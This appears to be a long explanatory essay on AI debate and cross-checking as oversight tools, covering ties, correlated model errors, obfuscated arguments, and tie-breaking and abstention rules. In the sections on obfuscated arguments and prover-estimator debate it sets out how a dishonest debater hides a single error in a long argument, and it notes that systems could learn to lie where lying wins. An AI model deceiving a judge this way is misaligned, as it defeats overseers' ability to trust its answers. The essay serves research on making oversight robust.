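Each model took three roles. As an answerer, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it read a short argument for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and either picked the better one or declared a tie. In a second version of the judging role, it scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie. In debates, two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

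Radharapu and colleagues found that models were neutral most often when answering questions. All five models became less neutral on every dataset when they had to compare two arguments. Debate reduced neutrality for nearly every model on political questions, matters of taste, unsolved problems, moral dilemmas and contested causes. The exceptions were two Llama models, which both declared more ties after debates about ambiguous texts. The smaller one also declared more ties after debates about social customs. Models acting as judges sided with "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, although the evidence is mixed, and favoured watching sports on television because it is convenient.

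The judges' instructions may explain part of this, since they listed qualities to consider such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. In their explanations, the judges wrote more about how well each argument was made than about which side it took. One of two texts is nearly always a little better written, so a judge who compares texts will pick a winner even when neither position is better.

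Radharapu and colleagues also swapped the debaters but kept the same judge, and the share of ties hardly changed. They conclude that the debate probably has little influence on a judge's stance. The share of ties measures this only indirectly, because a judge could change sides on many questions and still declare the same number of ties. The five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

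The finding means that a clear verdict from an AI judge is weak evidence that the question had a clear answer. A rule that sends only ties to human review would miss many of the value disputes that most need it. One remedy is to ask each system, before any debate, whether the question is debatable. The prompt needs to include that option explicitly, because in an early trial without it, GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers instead of taking a neutral position. The overseer also has to decide which divided questions still require an answer. For example, countries differ on whether drinking alcohol is legal, but someone who asks about one country should get a definite reply.

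Models can also wrongly call a settled question open. The Russian magazine Эксперт, in *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья* ("Can neural networks be trusted on health questions?"), reports a study from the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg in which ten models rated 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. The three strongest models gave the same rating to 90 of the claims, and medical experts disagreed with 28 of those 90 ratings (31%). In 26 of the 28, the models rated the claim disputed when the experts considered it true or false. One such claim was that rosehip tea raises blood sugar, which the experts rated false. The models responded that it could if the drinker added sugar or honey, which was not part of the claim.

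Whether a person sees such errors depends on the referral rule. If the procedure refers only disagreements, a person sees the 18 claims on which the models differed and none of the 28 joint errors. If it also treats "disputed" as an abstention, a person sees 26 of the 28 as well, but has many more claims to review, because models gave that rating in nearly 60% of cases, while the experts considered only 26% of the claims disputed.

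### How disputes end when the systems keep talking

Overseers often let systems discuss a disagreement before treating it as a tie. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran such discussions in *From Debate to Decision* to test a way of calibrating when to hand a case to a person. Their counts also show how disagreement changes during discussion.

The study used three models from different developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The main test had 4,158 questions in eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. In the first of four rounds, each model answered alone and gave a probability for every option. In each later round, each model received a summary of the reasoning and probabilities from the round before, then answered again.

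The three models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions (47%). After debate, they agreed on the right answer to 3,434 questions and on a wrong answer to 586, and still disagreed on 138 (3.3%). Of the 1,963 questions initially in dispute, 469 (24%) ended in agreement on a wrong answer. At most 138 remained in dispute, so at least 1,356 (69%) ended in agreement on the right answer.

That result is good for accuracy, but it means that an overseer who refers only final ties for human review would miss most errors. Even if all 138 ties would otherwise have been errors, the total would be 138 plus 586, or 724 errors, and the rule would catch 19% of them. The real share is lower, since the majority was probably right in some of the ties.

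| Questions | Number | Disputed at first | Wrong consensus at the end | Still tied | Most errors a tie rule could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 485 | 312 | 83 | 27 | 25% |
| Law | 551 | 388 | 162 | 45 | 22% |
| Chemistry | 566 | 288 | 63 | 9 | 13% |
| Physics | 650 | 313 | 58 | 22 | 28% |
| Mathematics | 676 | 256 | 35 | 10 | 22% |
| Economics | 422 | 135 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Health | 409 | 145 | 67 | 7 | 9% |
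| Psychology | 399 | 126 | 68 | 8 | 11% |
| All eight subjects | 4,158 | 1,963 | 586 | 138 | 19% |

The last two columns follow from Wang and colleagues' counts by subtraction and division. The ceiling was similar on two other tests, at 13% on LogiQA (logic questions) and 24% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

Consensus is stronger evidence of a correct answer when the models agreed from the start than when they first disagreed. The models agreed from the start on 2,195 questions, and 117 of these (5%) ended in a wrong consensus. When they first disagreed and then reached unanimity, about a quarter of the unanimous answers were wrong. An overseer who has kept the models' first answers can tell these two groups apart.

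She could therefore refer every question on which the first answers differed. A person would then review 469 of the 586 wrong consensuses (80%). But the total number of reviews would rise from 138 to 1,963, and on most of those questions the debate would have reached the right answer anyway.

The benefit of debate varies by subject. In engineering, it raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67.6% to 80.0%. In psychology, it raised accuracy only from 81.5% to 82.3%, while the number of disputes fell from 126 to 8, removing nearly all of the warning that disagreement had provided. A third of the psychology questions disputed at first ended in wrong consensus. Of the 469 disputes that ended in wrong consensus, 278 had already reached it after the first exchange, so stopping the debate then would have preserved the warning in fewer than half.

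Wang and colleagues attribute wrong consensus to social reinforcement, in which models adopt views the others have expressed. Their counts don't distinguish this from persuasion by a plausible argument. Unequal ability may also contribute. Working alone on the law questions, Qwen was right 39% of the time, Claude 61% and DeepSeek 64%. If a weak model defers to two stronger ones, it will usually move to a better answer, but when the stronger ones are wrong, its switch removes the last sign of doubt. Systems could also agree deliberately, which would look the same in the counts.

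### Errors that systems share

The systems sometimes agree on a wrong answer before they exchange any messages. In law, 27 of the 162 wrong consensuses arose on questions where the three models had agreed from the start. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong options, all three would have picked the same wrong option on less than one of the 551 questions. An even spread is unrealistic, because exam writers make some wrong options tempting. If every error had fallen on a single tempting option per question, independent errors would have produced about 48 such questions. The actual figure lies between these two, which suggests that the models often choose the same wrong options. On a few of the 27 questions, the official answer may be wrong and the models right.

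Systems that have nothing in common can still make errors on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of all questions are hard, and two systems answer every easy question correctly and 60% of the hard ones, with independent errors on the hard ones. Each system is then right 80% of the time. Both are wrong on 8% of all questions, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all questions. When the systems agree, they are right 89% of the time overall, but only 69% of the time on hard questions.

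The best recent evidence on how far models' errors overlap comes from peer review. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 1,404 papers, submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, with reviews by up to eight models from different families. Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers as closely as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Even combined, the eight models' reviews missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

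A standard result in statistics shows how correlation shrinks a panel. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have the correlation *ρ*, the average of their scores is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. No number of extra reviewers gets the panel beyond 1/*ρ*. (The range of 2.4 to 3.0 doesn't reveal the models' own correlation, because it compares them with human reviewers, whose errors also overlap.)

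Wei, Mueller and colleagues followed the panels through the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the final decision. The models' opinions moved together at every stage, and their shared errors persisted. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings grew closer to each other after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also asked nine AI systems to make the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. AI reviews can therefore pass a shared error to whoever decides next, which could include a human reviewer who starts from the systems' arguments.

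The team tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

The study measures agreement with human reviewers, who are often wrong about papers. As Newsroom America points out, its main measure of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. Some of the differences counted as shared errors may therefore be reasonable departures from human taste. That would not explain why reading one another's reviews brought the models closer together but no closer to anyone else.

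*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so disagreement between the systems could not have revealed them.

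One study had a panel of systems score papers, and the other had a panel look for errors. Averaging the scores preserves any bias the systems share. When findings are pooled instead, an error is caught if even one system finds it, but the pool also collects false alarms, which Litvak did not count. So if three systems accept an answer and a fourth points to a specific line that contradicts it, that line is more useful to the overseer than the three-to-one count, because she can check the line herself.

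GitHub's code review service uses both approaches. Its cheapest version uses four AI reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them report the same problem, so a bug that only one reviewer spots can go unreported. A more expensive version instead has an additional reviewer check the findings. In GitHub's own test of 219 proposed code changes, with a budget of $3 per review, two models from different companies caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best arrangement with one model, according to Help Net Security. Adding the second company's model caught, on balance, about one in eight of the critical bugs that the single model had missed. That is far below the 80% of errors that the first pair of independent systems exposed, although the comparison is rough, since the single model could also spend its budget on several runs.

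Buying systems from different companies helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes an experiment in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver. The researchers suspect shared training data, text written by other models, or similar methods of training models to behave well, but they haven't established the cause. Similar metaphors are only indirect evidence of similar mistakes, but they do show that using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different output.

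A designer can measure the overlap on her own cases by having each system answer questions with known answers on its own and counting how often both are wrong. On 200 yes/no questions, two systems that are each right 80% of the time would both be wrong about 8 times if their errors were independent and about 24 times if their errors overlapped as in the second pair. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large. She should count hard questions separately, because questions with known answers tend to be easier, and a figure from easy questions will make agreement look safer than it is on the cases where she most wants to rely on it.

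## When neither side of a debate can show the other wrong

An AI system can know that an answer is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. The debate can then end in a tie even if the honest system is as capable as its opponent. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, in debates between people about physics questions, and attributed it to what they called obfuscated arguments. These arguments reach a false conclusion through so many steps, with so few errors, that neither debater can say which step is wrong.

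### One error in a hundred steps

Suppose Alice argues in 100 steps that a bridge design is safe, and the conclusion follows only if every step is correct. One step is wrong. Bob knows the design is unsafe because he has seen many like it fail, but neither he nor Alice can find the wrong step. If the judge asks him about any single step, he can honestly say only that it has a 1% chance of being wrong.

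Narrowing the dispute doesn't help Bob. In the earlier debate about counting primes, he could always tell which half of the numbers contained a false count. Here he has to guess at every split, so the debate ends on the incorrect step only about once in 100 attempts. In the other 99, the judge sees Alice defend a correct step.

Bob would make the same complaint to the judge if Alice's argument were sound and he were lying. The table shows what a judge learns by checking steps at random and finding no error. It assumes she starts out believing that the claim is as likely to be false as true, and that the argument for a false claim has exactly one wrong step.

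| Steps checked, all correct | Chance of having found the error if there is one | Remaining probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 95 | 95% | 5% |

Ten checks give her almost no information. If she can make 95, she hardly needs a debate, since Alice could write out the whole argument for her to check.

Changing how the debaters earn points helps only a little. Barnes and Christiano score debaters on the probabilities they state, because a rule that picks the closer answer rewards exaggeration. If a step has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who claims 99.99% will beat one who honestly says 98%. Their scoring favours the honest figure on average. But in the bridge debate the advantage comes entirely from the one debate in 100 that lands on the error, so the scoring can't settle an individual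 dispute. Their debates also stop when neither side will give up part of its score to choose the next step, and Bob has little reason to do that for a 1% chance of reaching the error.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error will fall. Suppose *F* is a false claim and *A* is a statement that neither debater can settle. Alice offers two steps, "*A* is true" and "if *A* is true, then *F* is true". If *A* is true, the second step is wrong, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first step is wrong, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition is false. Either way, exactly one step is wrong, and Bob can't say which without settling *A*. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each step again without adding another error. Two steps become four, and after seven rounds, counting the first split, there are 128 steps with one error.

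The researchers could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look clearly different. They also had more than 20 subquestions before anyone had finished writing them out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single subquestion to side with the honest debater. This is good evidence that the tactic is easy to use, but weaker evidence that the errors are impossible to find, because the researchers didn't systematically show the arguments to other experts.

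Bob can also try to persuade the judge that he would have found any error in his opponent's sound-looking argument, or that his opponent would have found any error in his. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater runs a test which shows that the number has factors without finding them, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater replies that there is no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. The judge could learn that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, and so give weight to a failure to find a mistake in the proof but not to a failure to find a factor. In the physics debates, an expert may trust an argument because of a feeling acquired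 from solving hundreds of similar problems, which is hard to explain to a judge who hasn't solved them.

### Accepting, rejecting or leaving the claim open

In computer science, a checking procedure should be sound, meaning that it doesn't accept false claims, and complete, meaning that it does accept true ones. When an argument goes unrefuted, the procedure has to favor one goal over the other, because accepting the argument risks accepting a false claim and rejecting it risks rejecting a true one.

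Suppose a judge faces 200 claims, each with a 100-step argument. Half the claims are true, and the argument for each false one has a single hidden error. The judge can check ten steps per argument, which exposes about ten of the false claims. She cannot tell the other 190 arguments apart.

| Rule for unrefuted arguments | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Claims left open |
|---|---|---|---|
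| Accept | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 190 |

The judge gives up soundness if it accepts unresolved claims and completeness if it rejects them. Abstaining avoids both errors, but the judge then answers only ten of the 200 questions, all with "no". A human reviewer who reads only the same arguments will do no better on the other 190. She needs other evidence, such as a load test on a model of the bridge.

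A debater could avoid the problem by making every step available for checking. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols of this kind, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. These protocols require the debaters to write out the full argument in a form a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. If the debaters split the long argument into parts and explore only a few of them, the problem of hidden errors returns.

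### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still has Alice split her claim into subclaims, but an honest Bob no longer has to find the error. He only has to give reasonable probabilities for the subclaims, and Alice has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
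2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims whose answers together settle it. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth or falsity goes together. He might say, for example, that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and the protocol works out what those answers imply for the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them. If it differs in the other direction, she loses them.
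5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim with the probability Bob gave it.
6. At the end, a human judgement replaces the random draw, and Alice again gains or loses according to the size and direction of Bob's error.

In the bridge debate, Bob says that the design is unsafe and that each of the 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, with exactly one wrong. His figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison in step 4. She then picks a step and says that his 99% is too low. She is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time, but the other time she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

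0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice can't profit from an error that she can't locate either. (In practice, the debaters would split the 100 steps over several rounds, because Bob's task grows exponentially with the number of subclaims he has to consider at once.)

An honest prover can have trouble under the same rules. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and Bob lies by giving the same figures as before. Because he has spread one large lie over 100 small ones, Alice can pick any step and show that his 99% was too low, but she gains only 0.01, even though his answer to the main question was completely wrong.

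The protocol therefore guarantees success only for arguments that satisfy a stability condition. Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and let someone change them at random so that each one has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however the changes go together, the answer to the main claim changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε.

In the bridge argument, a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100. The paper contrasts this with the claim that most published studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A 25% chance of error in each supporting study can therefore make the claim certainly false, so ρ is 4.

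Each round is worth ρ times as much as the one before, with ρ set in advance by the designer, so that the human judgement at the end outweighs whatever Alice lost earlier. Alice also gets a small reward when an answer drawn from Bob's opening probability matches hers. With ρ set to 4 and one round of splitting, the reward rules give these averages.

| Alice's claim | Bob's estimates | Alice's average reward |
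|---|---|---|
| True, supported by two thirds of the studies | Honest | 0.0625 |
| True, supported by two thirds of the studies | Denies the claim, gives each supporting study 75% | 0.25 |
| True, with 100 necessary steps | Honest | 0.0625 |
| True, with 100 necessary steps | Denies the claim, gives each step 99% | 0.01 |
| False, with one hidden error in 100 steps | Honest | 0 |

Bob does worse by lying about the studies, because he must misstate each one by so much that Alice gains 0.25. But he does better by lying when the claim depends on 100 necessary steps, so training would teach him to deny true claims like this.

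The paper's completeness result shows that a prover who can answer every subclaim and whose argument is stable earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) over *d* rounds, whatever the estimator does. The soundness result shows that for any prover, including one with an unstable argument, some estimator using a comparable amount of computation can limit her average reward to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If both debaters play nearly as well as they can and stable arguments are nearly always available, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

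The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice can't find a stable argument for it. The paper justifies this on safety grounds, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. But Alice needs only one stable argument, and she may be able to replace a long chain of reasoning with several separate lines of evidence. In a debate about software, for instance, she could supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if any one test proves little. Mathematical proofs are harder to adapt this way, because one bad step can invalidate a proof. The paper suggests using automated proof checkers for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact ones.

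This protocol rejects both refuted claims and claims whose only known argument is too delicate, so a rejection should not count as a finding that the claim is false. If enough human reviewers are available, a designer might treat claims of the second kind as abstentions and refer them for review.

The guarantee concerns rewards averaged over many questions, so a single debate can still go to the wrong side. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by building one with access to the true answers. Nobody has that access in practice, so training would have to find such an estimator by other means. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, contained an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it by defining stability using the separate probability that each subclaim is wrong, as described above. The paper proposes experiments with language models but reports none.

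### Making the weak argument lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of questions with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then dispute one of them or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he shows that it is too sensitive, she loses at once.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when in fact a majority don't. As with the drug studies, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support. If Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a 25% chance of catching her. Even at 25%, he would catch her at least once in ten independent debates about 94% of the time. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could account for her majority, and Bob might have to check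 all 50 to find it. Under the new rules he doesn't have to, because he can point out that her majority depends on one paper.

Honesty is each debater's best strategy here, whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to each question separately if the debate is run enough times. The number of runs needed grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of finding a false statement in one run, so a few hundred runs make him nearly sure to find one.

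The paper also proves that this can't be improved much. Any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers needs about ρ^*d* questions to find the faulty subclaim. For the bridge argument, with its 100 necessary steps, that is on the order of 100 checks. A better procedure for resolving ties would have to use more than the answers themselves, such as known regularities in how people judge related questions.

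The main practical benefit for the overseer is that she can see from the record why Alice lost. If Bob found a false subclaim, she has evidence against that part of Alice's argument. If he showed that the argument was too sensitive, she has learned only that either Alice needs a better argument or someone must check every step.

### Letting the judge abstain

Both protocols settle an unresolved dispute against the prover. A designer can instead give the judge the choice of deciding for neither side. The experiment behind *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, from 2023, came close to this. Judges had to answer questions about short stories they weren't allowed to read, while two human debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and showed the judge brief quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Her score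 at the end was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability she gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she continued the debate.

A judge who stops at 50% confidence scores −1 whichever answer is right, before the deduction for extra rounds. At 90%, she scores −0.15 if she favoured the right answer and −3.32 if she favoured the wrong one. She therefore gets the best average score by stating what she really believes. The deduction of 0.05 per extra round gives her a reason to stop when another round would probably teach her little. At 99.5%, even a round that removed all doubt would raise her score by less than 0.05 on average.

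This is not full abstention, because the researchers still counted the answer that the judge considered more likely when they measured accuracy.

Judges were 84% accurate after debates and 74% accurate after questioning a single expert, and the debates were about a third shorter. In a third of the wrong decisions, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters could not answer her final reasoning. Requiring another round whenever the judge changes sides would address some of these errors before anyone considered a referral. In 46% of the wrong decisions, the honest debater had missed an argument or a piece of evidence, which more skilful debaters might do less often. The experiment provides less evidence about obfuscated arguments, since a debater could support many points with a verbatim quotation and few answers depended on a long chain of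 reasoning.

The main argument for giving the judge a real option to abstain is that it makes winning harder for a dishonest debater. When the judge must pick a side, the dishonest debater only has to seem slightly more convincing than the honest one. An option to abstain means the dishonest debater also needs a case that is strong enough by itself and that the honest debater has failed to answer.

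The option to abstain also makes the honest debater's task harder, because she too must now convince the judge, not just be more persuasive than her opponent. Suppose that in 100 debates the judge ends with more than 80% confidence in the honest answer in 60 cases, between 50% and 80% in 25, between 20% and 50% in ten, and below 20% in five. If the judge has to choose, the honest debater wins 85 debates and the dishonest one wins 15. If the judge abstains whenever neither answer reaches 80%, the honest debater wins 60 and the dishonest one wins five. Abstaining therefore cuts dishonest wins by two thirds and honest wins by less than a third, and it lowers the error rate among decided cases from 15% to about 8%, but it leaves 35 cases undecided.

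Both arguments hold in this example, but only because the judge's confidence tends to be accurate. After checking ten steps of the bridge argument and finding no errors, a careful judge would still be close to 50% confident and would abstain. A judge who took ten correct steps as proof of a sound argument would accept it, even with the option to abstain.

One argument for leaving abstention out is that forcing a choice is simpler, and that an occasional wrong decision matters little when debate is used mainly to train systems, no single mistake does much harm, and honest answers are rewarded more on average. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also limits its overall case to low-stakes settings, but it lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among its requirements. A good average does not remove that need. Suppose honest answers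 win 90% of ordinary debates but only 40% of those in which the other side can hide an error, and a tenth of all debates are of the second kind. Honesty still wins 85% of debates overall, but a system that can tell the two kinds apart will learn to lie in the second, where lying wins more often.

Good average performance is enough only if mistakes are roughly random. It does not reassure someone who has to approve a single bridge. She needs the option to abstain, even if the designer left it out during training. Whether to reward a system for an abstention is a separate decision, and it affects how hard the system will try to cause one.

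### When the honest side has the advantage

Supporters of debate can accept that the honest debater has a harder task because they expect truth to give her an advantage. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, examined that expectation in a simple mathematical model. A list of features describes the world, and each argument reveals the true value of one feature. The judge revises her belief correctly after each argument, but she hears only *N* arguments from each side. Kovařík and Carey also mention that a judge might ignore suspicious or uninformative debates.

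If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate reaches the truth, because either debater alone can reveal them all. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the result can be as wrong as possible. Three kinds of question illustrate this, and only some look like ties.

Suppose the answer is yes only if ten features are all present, and the judge thinks each is as likely to be present as absent. All ten are present, but the honest debater has time to show only five, while the opponent talks about irrelevant matters. The judge now gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Because the judge is confident in the wrong answer, a rule that sends only uncertain verdicts to human review won't catch the case. This is the bridge argument with the burden of proof on the person making it. Rejecting the claim for lack of proof can look like a decision on the merits here.

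Suppose instead that the answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. If the judge thinks each feature is as likely to be present as absent, her belief stays at 50% until someone reveals the last one, so she should abstain and can tell that she should. But if she thinks each feature is unlikely to be present, every one that turns up reverses her verdict, so she is confident after each argument and whoever speaks last wins.

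In the third case, a dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that would ruin the honest answer, and the honest debater has to spend a turn showing that an equally unlikely fact removes the problem. The dishonest debater can use up the judge's patience by repeating this or by raising problems that take several turns to answer. The judge may end with a clear view based on whatever she heard before time ran out.

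Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak, a check that doesn't rely on the judge's confidence. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. In their model, if the judge would end at 80% for one order and 30% for the other, the worst error is at least half the gap, or 25 percentage points. An overseer can run the debate in each order with fresh copies of the systems and treat a large difference as a tie, even if the judge was sure both times. A small difference is less informative because a debate can give the same wrong result in either order, as the one about ten necessary features does.

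Debate does much better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each argument then adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, so the order makes no difference, and each debater does best by presenting the strongest evidence first. The judge can then stop once the remaining arguments are too weak to change who wins. Suppose the odds favour Alice by 8 to 1, which is 3 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, and Bob's latest argument moved the scale by 0.5. If he has four arguments left, none stronger than the last, they can move it by at most 2, which still leaves Alice ahead by 2 to 1. If the odds were only 2 to 1 before those four arguments, Bob could still overtake Alice, so a debate that ran out of time there would leave the question unsettled.

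The model leaves out much of what happens in real debates. Its debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. They also can't make broad claims that commit them to details later, an ability Kovařík and Carey consider critical to whether debate works. Its judge never misreads an argument. Even so, the model favours the same kind of argument as the stability condition, one that rests on many separate observations. Such an argument can survive a few errors, and a judge who samples some of the observations learns something about the rest. An overseer can therefore ask both debaters, before the debate begins, how many of their supporting points would have to be wrong for their conclusion to fail. If the answer is one, and there are more points than anyone can check, she should expect a tie or an unreliable verdict.

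## Choosing the verdict that follows a tie

When a debate or cross-check ends in a tie, the overseer still needs a rule for what to do next. Suppose an AI system has written a fix for a hospital's appointment software, and two other systems check it. System A reports that the fix works, while system B reports that it will erase some appointments. They have used up their rounds, and the overseer can't read the code.

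### The possible rules

She can reject the repair until somebody shows that it works. This protects patients from a faulty repair and gives anyone who wants the repair installed a reason to bring better evidence, such as a trial on a copy of the appointment list. But it also delays sound repairs, and anyone who can keep the question unresolved can block one.

She can accept the repair unless somebody shows a fault. This default suits work where mistakes are easy to undo, or where refusing does more harm than making a mistake, but it gives up soundness because it lets through any false argument that nobody can refute. Rejecting by default gives up completeness instead.

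A rule that keeps the present state of affairs after a tie rejects a new repair. But if the hospital installed the repair last week and B objects today, the same rule leaves the repair in place. The rule avoids undoing things that people have already planned around. Its weakness is that the verdict depends on whether the repair or the objection came first.

Following the system with the better record makes sense if the record comes from similar cases. This rule keeps the number of errors low, but it treats all errors as equally bad.

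Following the more cautious system means taking the recommendation that would do less harm if it were wrong. When the choice is whether to install new software, this usually means not installing it. The rule is more useful when the systems recommend different actions. If they disagree over whether a contract requires 30 or 60 days' notice, a supplier who gives 60 days is safe on either reading. But if one system always warns of danger, the rule would follow it in every tie. Sometimes both options are also dangerous, as when the old software loses appointments too.

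Drawing lots is quick, and neither side can influence the draw. It is a reasonable way to choose between two equally good answers. But it is a poor rule for the repair, because it ignores the systems' records and approves half of the disputed repairs, however dangerous they are.

Finally, she can abstain and refer the case to a programmer. This helps only if the programmer can learn, in time, something that the systems could not show her.

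### The burden of proof

Courts have long needed a rule for ties. In Roman law, Paulus, in *Digest XXII, 3, 2*, placed the burden of proof on whoever affirms a fact, not whoever denies it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on how to settle ties in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung disease. An administrative judge found the evidence on each side equally convincing and decided for him under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which gave ties to the claimant. The Supreme Court struck the rule down. A 1946 statute puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order, and the Court took this to mean that that party loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

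Both ways of breaking the tie had a rationale. A law review article on the case, *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries*, describes the benefits programme as humanitarian, meant to compensate miners for a crippling illness. Someone who shares that view may prefer to pay some undeserved claims rather than turn away sick miners. The Court based its decision on what "burden of proof" meant in 1946, without weighing those two harms. The designer of an AI procedure has to weigh the harms of each kind of error herself, unless a law settles the matter.

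The judgment also distinguishes the burden of persuasion from the burden of production. The party with the burden of persuasion loses a tie, and except for certain defences that burden stays with the same party throughout. The burden of production is the duty to produce evidence, and it can pass back and forth. In the repair dispute, the overseer might give A the burden of persuasion. Once A has shown that the repair passes its tests, B has to produce something specific, such as a kind of appointment that the repair would erase. If B produces nothing, the overseer can settle the dispute in A's favour.

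Requiring a system to identify the faulty step when it objects gets rid of empty objections, but it also prevents an honest system from objecting when it can detect that a conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. The requirement should therefore apply only where a real fault would be fairly easy to point to.

A rule for who loses a tie doesn't determine how strong the evidence must be. In *The Burdens of Proof*, Nance treats the choice of who bears the burden as only one component of the burden of persuasion. If a repair only has to be more likely sound than not, who bears the burden matters only at exactly even odds. If it has to be 91% likely to be sound, the party with the burden also loses every case between 50% and 91%.

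Kaplow (2011) argues in *Burden of Proof* that a legal system aiming at social welfare should decide how strong the evidence must be by looking at the consequences. Requiring little evidence deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones. He finds that the best requirement depends on almost entirely different factors from the familiar rule that the more probable side wins. The same approach works for AI systems, and the calculation is simpler because the overseer chooses among only a few actions.

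### Choosing by cost

The calculation goes back to early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where rejecting a character means declining to identify it. In 1970 he published a general account of the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states his rule for yes/no questions. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is yes, let every error cost 1, and let abstaining cost *c*, which is less than one half. Then

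- answer yes if *p* > 1 − *c*,
- answer no if *p* < *c*,
- abstain otherwise.

The rule picks the option with the smallest expected loss: 1 − *p* for answering yes, *p* for answering no, and *c* for abstaining, where *p* is the probability that yes is correct. If *c* is 0.2, the system should answer yes when *p* is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and abstain in between.

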